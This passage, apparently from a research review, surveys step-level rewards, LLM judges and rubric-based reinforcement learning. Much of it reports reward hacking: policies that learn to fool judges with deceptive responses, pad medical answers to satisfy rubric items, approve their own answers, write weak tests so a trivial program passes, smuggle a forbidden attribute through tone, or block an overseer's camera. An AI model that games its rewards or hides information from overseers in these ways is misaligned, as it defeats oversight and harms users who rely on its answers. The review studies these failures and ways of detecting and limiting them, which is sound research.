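A turn with p = 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 if the attempt succeeds and −0.2 if it fails. A poor turn with p = 0.3 receives 0.3 if the attempt succeeds and −0.7 if it fails. No turn in a failed attempt can receive a positive reward, but good turns are penalized less than bad ones. The formula comes from subtracting the average of each reward, assuming both averages are one half.

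Every training question has a known correct answer, and o depends on it, although the paper's title calls these tasks non-verifiable. Only the individual searches have no known correct answer. Like DM-PRM, the method divides the credit for a known result.

The team trained policies with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven sets of factual questions. The table shows average accuracy for the instruction-tuned policies.

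| Reward | 3B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Best method using outcomes only | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| Outcomes and an untrained Qwen3-8B step grader | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| Principle Process Reward | 37.5% | 40.0% |

On three of the question sets, the 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 49.1% when the trainer combined the two rewards with the formula above, 44.6% when it added all the step scores to the final reward, and 38.4% when it used the raw step scores without adjustment. Removing the principles from the grader's instructions lowered the average to 35.5%.

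However, the trained grader classified only 61.3% of steps correctly on a benchmark the team built from real search logs, compared with 59.0% for the same model before training. The larger difference was in how reliably it returned a usable score. It almost always did, while the untrained graders failed to in roughly 10% to 30% of cases. The improvement may therefore come more from steady scores tied to the right answer than from good judgments of individual searches.

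The formula also gives the agent an incentive to add unnecessary searches. After a success, every turn earns at least zero, so extra searches that the grader rates well could raise the agent's total. This didn't happen in the experiment Xu and colleagues describe, where the agent settled on one search per question.

### Tracing faults to lines of code

A judge can do more than score a step if a fault has a definite location. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* to train a model to write small interactive web applications. There is no reference application. People set rules and priorities, and a language model follows them to turn each request into a rubric of what the application should do, such as opening a panel after a click.

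The judge assesses the source code. An application gets 0 if its format or code is invalid and 0.1 if the code is valid but wouldn't run. Otherwise it gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it breaks and how serious the failures are. For every failure, the judge also identifies the code that probably caused it, and the system adds related code, such as functions that call the faulty one. The trainer uses these diagnoses to weight the GRPO update for each token.

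| Code | Application with a negative advantage | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Probably caused a failure | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Related to that code | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Suppose a timer application has a broken reset button and an advantage of −0.58. The button's code gets −1.74 and unrelated code gets −0.58. If the other applications in the group are worse, the same timer might have an advantage of +1.73. The button's code then gets +1.73 and the sound code gets +2.08, so training still reinforces the broken button, but less than the sound code.

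The policy did worse when Jin and colleagues penalized the faulty code in every application. The table shows the share of tasks passed on MiniAppBench, a test of interactive applications.

| Training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.85% |
| Reward of 1 only if every requirement is met | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward, faulty code always penalized | 37.00% |
| Graded reward with the diagnostic weights | 41.25% |

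Adding the locations to the graded reward improved results by 8.25 points, more than the gain from replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the graded one. But the weights also make the updates on bad applications larger overall. The main ablation has no run that applies the same weights to randomly chosen code, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on accurate diagnoses.

### Paragraphs and revisions

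Faults in prose are harder to locate, because a report can be unconvincing even when no single sentence is faulty. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to step rewards for writing without a reference answer, treating each paragraph of a report as a step.

The policy receives a question and an outline, then writes eight candidates for each paragraph of the report. A judge gives each candidate three scores from 0 to 5, for following the outline, coherence with the earlier text and relevance to the question. The reward is the average of the three scores, and GRPO compares the rewards of the eight candidates. Because all eight continue the same text, the advantage reflects only the new paragraph.

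With this training, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's overall score rose from 35.85 to 38.84, and the model outperformed a policy trained with one score per report. Crediting every paragraph with the whole report's total also worked less well, even with more samples per update. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. A Qwen judge ranked the methods in the same order, which makes it less likely that the policy had merely learned to suit Gemini's scoring.

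None of the three criteria covers factual accuracy, so a fluent paragraph with the wrong legal deadline could get full marks. A paragraph also gets no credit for making a later one better, because its reward doesn't depend on anything written after it.

In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score a different kind of step, the passages in a model's reasoning that point out a problem in its draft. They found that long reasoning helps much less with writing than with mathematics. For one 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 24.6% to 73.9%, but raised the score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, only from 78.2 to 79.1. The reasoning about writing consisted mostly of planning, with little checking or backtracking.

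An 8-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate examples of drafting and revising. During reinforcement learning, a judge scored each revision in the model's reasoning +1 if the problem it identified was real, the proposed change fitted the rubric and the change appeared in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The process reward was the average score over all revisions. Adding it to the reward for the final text raised the WritingBench score from 82.22 to 83.80.

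The scores for revisions are based on a rubric, but the reward for the final text comes from comparing it with a reference response. If the text loses that comparison, the revisions receive no reward. Liu and colleagues included this rule to stop the policy from earning rewards for elaborate revisions of bad writing.

For fiction, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a judge to compare whole story continuations on qualities such as coherence and originality, without scoring steps. No study appears to have trained a policy on step scores for advice or fiction without a reference text. The paragraph method could probably extend to advice and fiction, but its results so far come from training on structured reports, where an outline already sets the purpose of each part.

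### Supervising the judge's reasons

All of these methods except Lean depend on a judge, which can be right for the wrong reasons. When a judge chooses between two responses, it can be right half the time by guessing, and perhaps more often by preferring the longer or better-formatted one.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the experts. The experts gave four reasons, including that the other response never named the product and exceeded the character limit. o3 identified both of these faults. o3-mini gave none of the four reasons and instead praised the chosen response's emoji and its heading, which promised ads under 100 characters.

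Models that judge responses often choose the right one but give a flawed critique. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with critiques that people had written for the same responses. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those made by a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In mathematics, the same models rarely reached a right answer by bad reasoning.

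Rewarding a judge only for its final choice can make its reasons worse, because careful checking takes more effort than relying on a superficial cue and earns no extra reward when both point to the same winner. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, this training lowered the share of people's reasons that the judge also gave from 25.1% to 21.1%, and from 23.9% to 16.8% for creative writing. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

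This seems to conflict with the result from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, where a model learned to find faulty steps although it was rewarded only for predicting whether the answer was right. That model also had just two options, so the number of options can't fully explain the difference. The reason is probably that shortcuts such as length and style work better on preference data than on algebra.

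The remedy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is to reward the judge's reasons as well as its choice. People's comments on each pair become a list of separate points, and another model matches the judge's reasons to them one to one. The reward is

R = R_reasons × R_choice

R_choice is 1 if the judge picks the right winner and 0 otherwise. R_reasons is higher when the reasons that match people's points come earlier in the judge's list. If people made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, R_reasons is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the first and second reasons match instead, it is 0.5. Using R_reasons alone as the reward failed because the judge began to choose winners that contradicted its own analysis.

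With this reward, the judge recovered 37.2% of people's reasons and averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks, up from 80.3% when trained on choices alone. A policy trained with the judge also improved, scoring 69.1% on creative writing instead of 62.0%.

Most preference data contain no written comments, so *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* adds a model that predicts how well a critique would match a human one. This predictor learns from the pairs that have human critiques and then scores the rest. The judge gets 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its critique is good. The team retrains the predictor throughout because the judge's critiques change during training, and a fixed predictor became less accurate. Using the bonus only where human critiques existed was worse than not using it, perhaps because it made the rewards inconsistent across the data.

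The paper reports that the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven published scores average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points. The effect on a policy was clearer, as responses from a policy trained with this judge won 52.3% of comparisons against those from a policy trained with a choice-only judge, and lost 39.4%. The first policy's responses were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the wins.

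Both methods compare the judge's reasons with a person's. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the judgments one criterion at a time. The judge writes a rubric, decides which response is better on each criterion and then picks a winner. A separate model, called a probe, receives only the two responses and a single criterion, so the judge's other verdicts and final choice can't influence its answer. The judge earns a reward for each verdict that agrees with the probe's. During training, a reference rubric also guides which criteria the judge writes.

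The table compares 4-billion-parameter judges with evaluations derived from people's comments.

| Training | Right winner | Match with people's criteria | Right verdicts on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 30.2% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the winner only | 74.9% | 27.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method without the probe | 75.6% | 32.5% | 56.5% |
| Full method without the reference rubric | 76.2% | 28.8% | 63.4% |
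| Full method | 76.7% | 35.3% | 65.8% |

Training on the winner alone again improved the choices but worsened the reasons. The probe mainly improved the verdicts, while the reference rubric mainly improved the selection of criteria. The benefit was smaller for a policy trained with preferences from the 8-billion-parameter version, which had an average win rate of 48.8% on two chat tests, compared with 47.1% for both a scalar preference model and an earlier rubric judge.

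The probe needs no human critiques, but it was trained on a much larger model's evaluations, so it will score that model's consistent errors as correct. Human critiques avoid this problem but cost more, and models can't yet replace them easily. Even the best of the 19 models tested in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* recovered only about 40% of people's reasons. That figure may not be far below human agreement, since two people may also give different reasons for the same choice.

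## How policies game rubrics and judges, and what limits it

A policy can exploit errors in a judge, just as it can in a scalar preference model or a step scorer. It can also meet most of a rubric's criteria as written and still give a bad answer.

### Recognizing hacking without a true score

Hacking is easy to see when the task has known answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school problems with judges that never saw the stored answers. Over 150 steps, a 3-billion-parameter judge went from accepting 57% of one policy's answers to 91%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. The accepted mistakes could be subtle, as when a larger judge passed a solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

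Without stored answers, a designer has to look for the same pattern using a substitute for accuracy. The warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality stalls or falls. A measure is independent if the policy can't raise it by exploiting the same errors. It could be a judge from another model family, criteria that training never used, or a panel of human experts, who are usually too expensive to grade every checkpoint. The measure doesn't have to be perfect. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that a fixed bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make them fall while the training judge's scores rise.

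*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates judge errors from gaps in the rubric. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the judges. Among the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting half of a two-part criterion or a claim that the response only implied.

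In the second comparison, the three models judged without the rubric and preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of medical prompts. With the rubric, they had preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8%. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content, so a more accurate judge can't correct for what the rubrics leave out.

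A second judge is no longer an independent check once the policy has learned to fool it too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold" judge, then used the small judges to train policies. Policies trained with judges that did not reason before scoring eventually got lower scores from the gold judge, as expected. Policies trained with judges that did reason first got high scores from the gold judge by writing deceptive responses, which also fooled the judge of a public benchmark. The researchers discovered the deception by reading the responses, since it did not show in the scores.

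Designers can also test a judge by deleting the part of a response that meets a criterion and checking whether the judge still gives credit. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, had GPT-5.5 remove everything that met a criterion from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The judge gave credit to a response that only mentioned that guidelines vary by region. A designer could run this test before training, but it can't reveal faults that no criterion covers.

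### Planting a bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created the flaw themselves so that they would know when a policy exploited it. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5 · b

J_clean is an ordinary judge's rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a planted feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the total reward and tracked the two parts separately. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature both passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of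 thresholds and used the most common starting step.

The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
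| Following instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Following instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Health advice | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health advice | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health advice | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |

Within each task, the policy exploited a bias sooner if the favored feature tended to appear in good responses, probably because training reinforced the two together. The policy never exploited the bias toward blessings when following instructions or the format bias when giving health advice, and the team suspects this is because it rarely produced those features by chance. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) similarly predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first. They multiplied how often the policy produced each flaw by how often the judge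 accepted it.

Reward hacking made the policies worse at following instructions. On a separate test of this skill, policies trained on biased rewards scored 23.7% to 27.3%, compared with 31.7% for the untrained model and 33.3% for the policy trained on the clean reward. A team that relied on Arena-Hard, where a model judges the responses, would have missed this damage, because the policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 there, while the policy trained on the clean reward scored 8.5.

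Wang and colleagues also built a detector, an AI agent that reads the training log. It is given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate rewards. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it took hold. The best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hacking took hold was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the model behind it. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs.

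These results probably overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Each run had one planted bias, but a real judge has many that overlap. The comparison also includes only runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### Criteria that make up for one another

A rubric can encourage hacking even if the judge applies it perfectly. In the earlier deposit example, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, Answer C gets the legal deadline wrong but scores 7/12, the same as Answer B, which gets it right.

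A weighted sum also makes easy criteria the best targets for training. Suppose a policy gives the right deadline 20% of the time and never meets the two easy criteria worth 2 points each. Learning enough law to give the right deadline 60% of the time would raise its expected reward by 0.4 × 5/12, or 0.17. Meeting both easy criteria every time would raise it by 4/12, or 0.33, and might take only a few stock sentences.

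*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measured the effect on medical advice. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria. Its coverage, the usual rubric score on HealthBench, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, scored on physician-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both, so the difference came from the criteria rather than the judge. Two judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%.

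The trained policy's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the policy replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral in text.

The incentive to game the reward existed before any training. In edited versions of the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

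They then trained policies with the same criteria but combined or adjusted the scores in different ways.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
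| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. A group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the deposit example, a designer might put the three legal criteria in one group worth 10 and leave politeness worth 2. Answer C would then fall from 7/12 to 2/12, the same score as the polite answer with no useful law in it. But answer B would fall to zero even though it states the right deadline, so grouping also discards some useful partial credit.

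ProRubric, the study's own method, uses a language model to rewrite each group as a single description with a failure clause. The group earns no credit if the response triggers that clause, for example by delaying urgent care. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked almost as well, which fits Gunjal's finding that holistic scoring gave the best results. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while simple grouping and an overall score each recovered at most 3.2.

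Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to missing criteria, while the clinical study attributes it to combining scores with a weighted sum. Both probably contribute. Changing only how the scores were combined helped considerably, but even ProRubric ended 17 points below the untrained model, and its responses were still three times as long. The damage also depends on the task. On writing tasks, appropriateness rose by 16.0 points under the weighted sum, and both judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy.

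### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, still computes the reward as a weighted sum, but at each training step it leaves out a random 30% to 50% of each prompt's criteria, keeping at least three. All rollouts for a prompt share the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

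Yang and colleagues' intuition is that a shortcut aimed at one criterion earns a reward only when that criterion counts. Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first response and 1 for the second, so the single-criterion response gets a noisier signal. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have established this mechanism.

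They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on prompts from other datasets. Without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. The next table gives the stronger judge's scores for that policy.

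| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% hidden | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% hidden | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout reduced the later decline but hardly changed the peak. In science, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a much better policy than training with dropout for 600 steps. The gains were smaller or less consistent in smaller models. Each condition was run only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

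Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing them as a block raises that to 50%, and this version did better in both subjects at every model size. Hiding 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished responses did worse still, perhaps because it concentrated training on the criteria the policy was already exploiting.

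### When a policy grades itself

Using the policy as its own judge removes the need for a second model but creates another way to raise the reward. Dash and colleagues tested this on instructions whose results a program can check. The policy answered each prompt and then graded its answer against a checklist, using the same parameters for both. Its score on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

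The policy could earn more reward by writing better answers or by approving more answers, and the update doesn't distinguish between the two. In the earlier example of the mystery novels, wrongly accepting the answer without authors would raise its reward from 0.8 to 1.0. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as a separate judge had left the score unchanged. Training can't make a frozen judge more lenient, though the judge can still be wrong.

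The team stabilized self-grading by also training the model to grade, both on examples with known labels and on recent answers where its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also took several votes per checklist item and penalized "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The separate GPT-OSS judges produced much larger gains by step 200, so self-grading still looks weaker, although the training lengths differ.

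### Comparing the remedies

Criteria can also change in response to what the policy does. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, DR Tulu adds negative rules during training as new exploits appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. In MetaRubric, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores for each criterion, based on whether the response meets it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. The response gets credit for the lowest of the three. Fan and Yoon also revise vague criteria between training stages, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location."

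MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with stored answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed judge. It also rewards the policy for including facts from reference answers, so the gain doesn't come only from closing loopholes.

Stronger judges limit hacking but take more compute to run. In Wang's experiment with the smallest policy, judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers late in training. Retraining a judge on new responses requires labels from outside the training loop. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image-generation system that repeatedly retrained its judge on the judge's own labels. Each retraining helped only briefly, and the judge's best correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

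Mahmoud's team found a signal for early stopping that requires no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy is to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end of training.

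But the signal depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Early stopping may also come too late, since appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeat of the clinical experiment.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Added cost | Result on an independent measure |
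|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding criteria at random | The remaining criteria still cover what matters | Almost none | Stronger judge: up 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science |
| Criteria that must hold together | A model can group them sensibly | One pass over each rubric before training | Unseen physician criteria: 26.0 to 34.9 |
| Penalties through failure clauses | The designer can name the fault in advance | Part of rewriting the rubric | Unseen physician criteria: 34.5 to 36.8 |
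| Revising criteria during training | Reference answers and trusted judgments exist | Extra prompts and grading | Stored answers: up 6.0 to 20.4 points |
| A stronger judge | Its errors are rarer and harder to exploit | A higher price for every grade | Panel without a rubric: medical quality fell by 0.95 points on a 7-point scale instead of 2.26 |
| Retraining the judge | New labels come from outside the loop | New labels each round | Outside panel: updates on the judge's own labels failed |
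| Early stopping | A reliable signal peaks when quality does | Regular checks | Panel with the rubric: within 100 steps of the best score |

A penalty for drifting from the starting model also adds little overhead, but in the clinical study it restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

The program that checked self-grading was the strongest independent measure in these experiments, followed by PubMedQA's stored answers. The tests of dropout, grouping and stronger judges used language models to grade responses. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. Mahmoud's panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the team measured that agreement on individual criteria, not on which response was better overall.

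## Whether supervising the process makes models safer

Most remedies for reward hacking try to improve how trainers measure results. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, instead proposes relying less on results. It was published by Ought, the research organization that developed the AI research assistant Elicit.

One of their examples is an adviser for business decisions. A developer could train it on the returns that followed its recommendations, which rewards whatever looks good in hindsight. Or the developer could train it to recommend actions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each proposal. The adviser trained on returns may discover strategies that nobody would have thought of, including dishonest ways to raise the reported returns. The adviser trained on the supervisor's judgment is rewarded for such a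 strategy only if the supervisor endorses it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expect training on results to become dangerous as models improve, because no practical measure fully separates results that are good from results that only seem good. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is the easiest way to get a high score, a capable enough system will eventually do it. They also see a practical advantage in supervising the process, since people can judge the reasoning behind a 30-year forecast even though its results arrive too late to train on. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

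The argument assumes that someone can divide a long task into short steps that make sense individually, and that the supervisor can recognize a good step.

### Two predictions about performance

An alignment tax is the performance that developers lose by choosing a safer method. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is safer and their PRM also picked more correct answers than their ORM. If they are right, even developers under pressure to release the most capable model would have a reason to adopt it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* presents this advantage as conditional on the results extending beyond mathematics.

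So far, the benefits of process supervision have extended only partly to other subjects. Lee's team found no general advantage for PRMs across 14 subjects, and policies trained on a PRM's scores alone often learned to exploit them. The claim that process supervision makes models safer was based on argument rather than measurement. The closest measurement is Uesato's finding that process feedback reduced the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning. That is a benefit, but a model that makes fewer algebra mistakes isn't necessarily less likely to game its reward.

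Researchers at Ought were less optimistic about the performance of process supervision. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) split questions about scientific papers into subtasks for separate language-model calls. A person then inspected the failures and refined the subtasks responsible. On one task, describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. The researchers thought process supervision was ahead at the time only because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. They expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision" on performance unless there was scalable infrastructure for process supervision.

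In mathematics, the success of DeepSeek-R1 with answer checks fits this forecast. It is an imperfect test, because Reppert's team was thinking of pipelines designed by people, not PRMs. The forecast also looks weaker where answers are hard to check. For written proofs, for example, DeepSeek trained a grader to examine the whole argument. Outcome-based training has therefore done best on tasks with reliable answers, where Ought's argument matters least.

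### Three ways to reward a step

Several kinds of reward are called "process supervision", and Ought's argument fits some better than others. The table shows three of them applied to a business adviser that proposes launching a product.

| Basis of the reward | Question about the proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the sales forecast follow from the data? | Lightman's PRM |
| Later results | How often does success follow from this point? | Math-Shepherd's labels |
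| Foresight | Does an overseer expect the launch to help? | MONA |

Rewarding a step for its later results is still outcome supervision, even though the score arrives earlier. If the adviser can inflate the reported returns, a step that sets up the fraud gets a high score.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit a step for later rewards, even if the step's own correctness score doesn't depend on them. In the step-score version of GRPO, for example, an early step earns credit for making later steps score well, even if it does so by making them easier to fake.

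### MONA

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train models without crediting an action for rewards that come at later steps. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, a forum essay on Ought's proposal, treats MONA as a new name for the idea in that proposal.

In situation s, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a that maximizes

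r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward, and approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted because an action gets no credit for later rewards. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps whose purpose the overseer can see.

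Approval is an estimate of value based on judgment instead of observed results. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equaled the value under an expert's policy, a perfectly optimized MONA agent would do at least as well as the expert. But they rule out computing approval from the consequences of the agent's actions, which they say excludes methods such as Math-Shepherd.

In their main coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. A judge scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of those tests it passes. One problem in the dataset is to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, and a program that always answers "True" passes them all.

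Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model this kind of trick. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on those tests. Both models received the same rewards for each step, so scoring the steps didn't prevent the hack. MONA prevented it by keeping the program's reward away from the test-writing step.

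The researchers designed the task to invite this trick and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as writing a program that stores the expected outputs.

A second experiment shows what happens when approval depends on results. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. In this artificial dataset, nationality always predicts the right decision and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. MONA didn't, and its model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality. Farquhar and colleagues then based approval on a frozen model's decision about the rewritten text. The hints about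 nationality returned, even though the optimization was still short-sighted.

In the loan task, MONA gives up only performance that the designers didn't want, but on other tasks it would also give up performance they did want. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move in advance, so a MONA agent would have had little chance of learning it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

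A trainer can compromise by crediting each action with rewards from a short horizon of later steps. One experiment tested this in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. When approval was unreliable, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. When the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera and collect the reward twice.

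### Right answers by the wrong method

MONA's experiments use tasks built to produce hacking, whereas *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) searches ordinary benchmarks for correct answers that skip the reasoning a problem is meant to test. One problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers and found the primes without the number theory the problem called for.

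A panel of language models found such shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to contest problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the two harder sets, 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers relied on a shortcut, the highest share of any model tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest share, at 8.2%.

Ren and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts experts identified and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. But with those error rates, misses outnumber false alarms only when more than about 30% of solutions contain a shortcut. The reported rates could therefore be too high for the models with the fewest shortcuts.

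They conjecture that training on final answers causes the behavior, since guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up, but they ran no training experiment to test this. Comparisons between versions of the same model give the conjecture mixed support. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three Gemini versions. It fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in Opus 4.8. If reinforcement learning on answers does encourage shortcuts, something else in the training of most newer versions has outweighed that effect.

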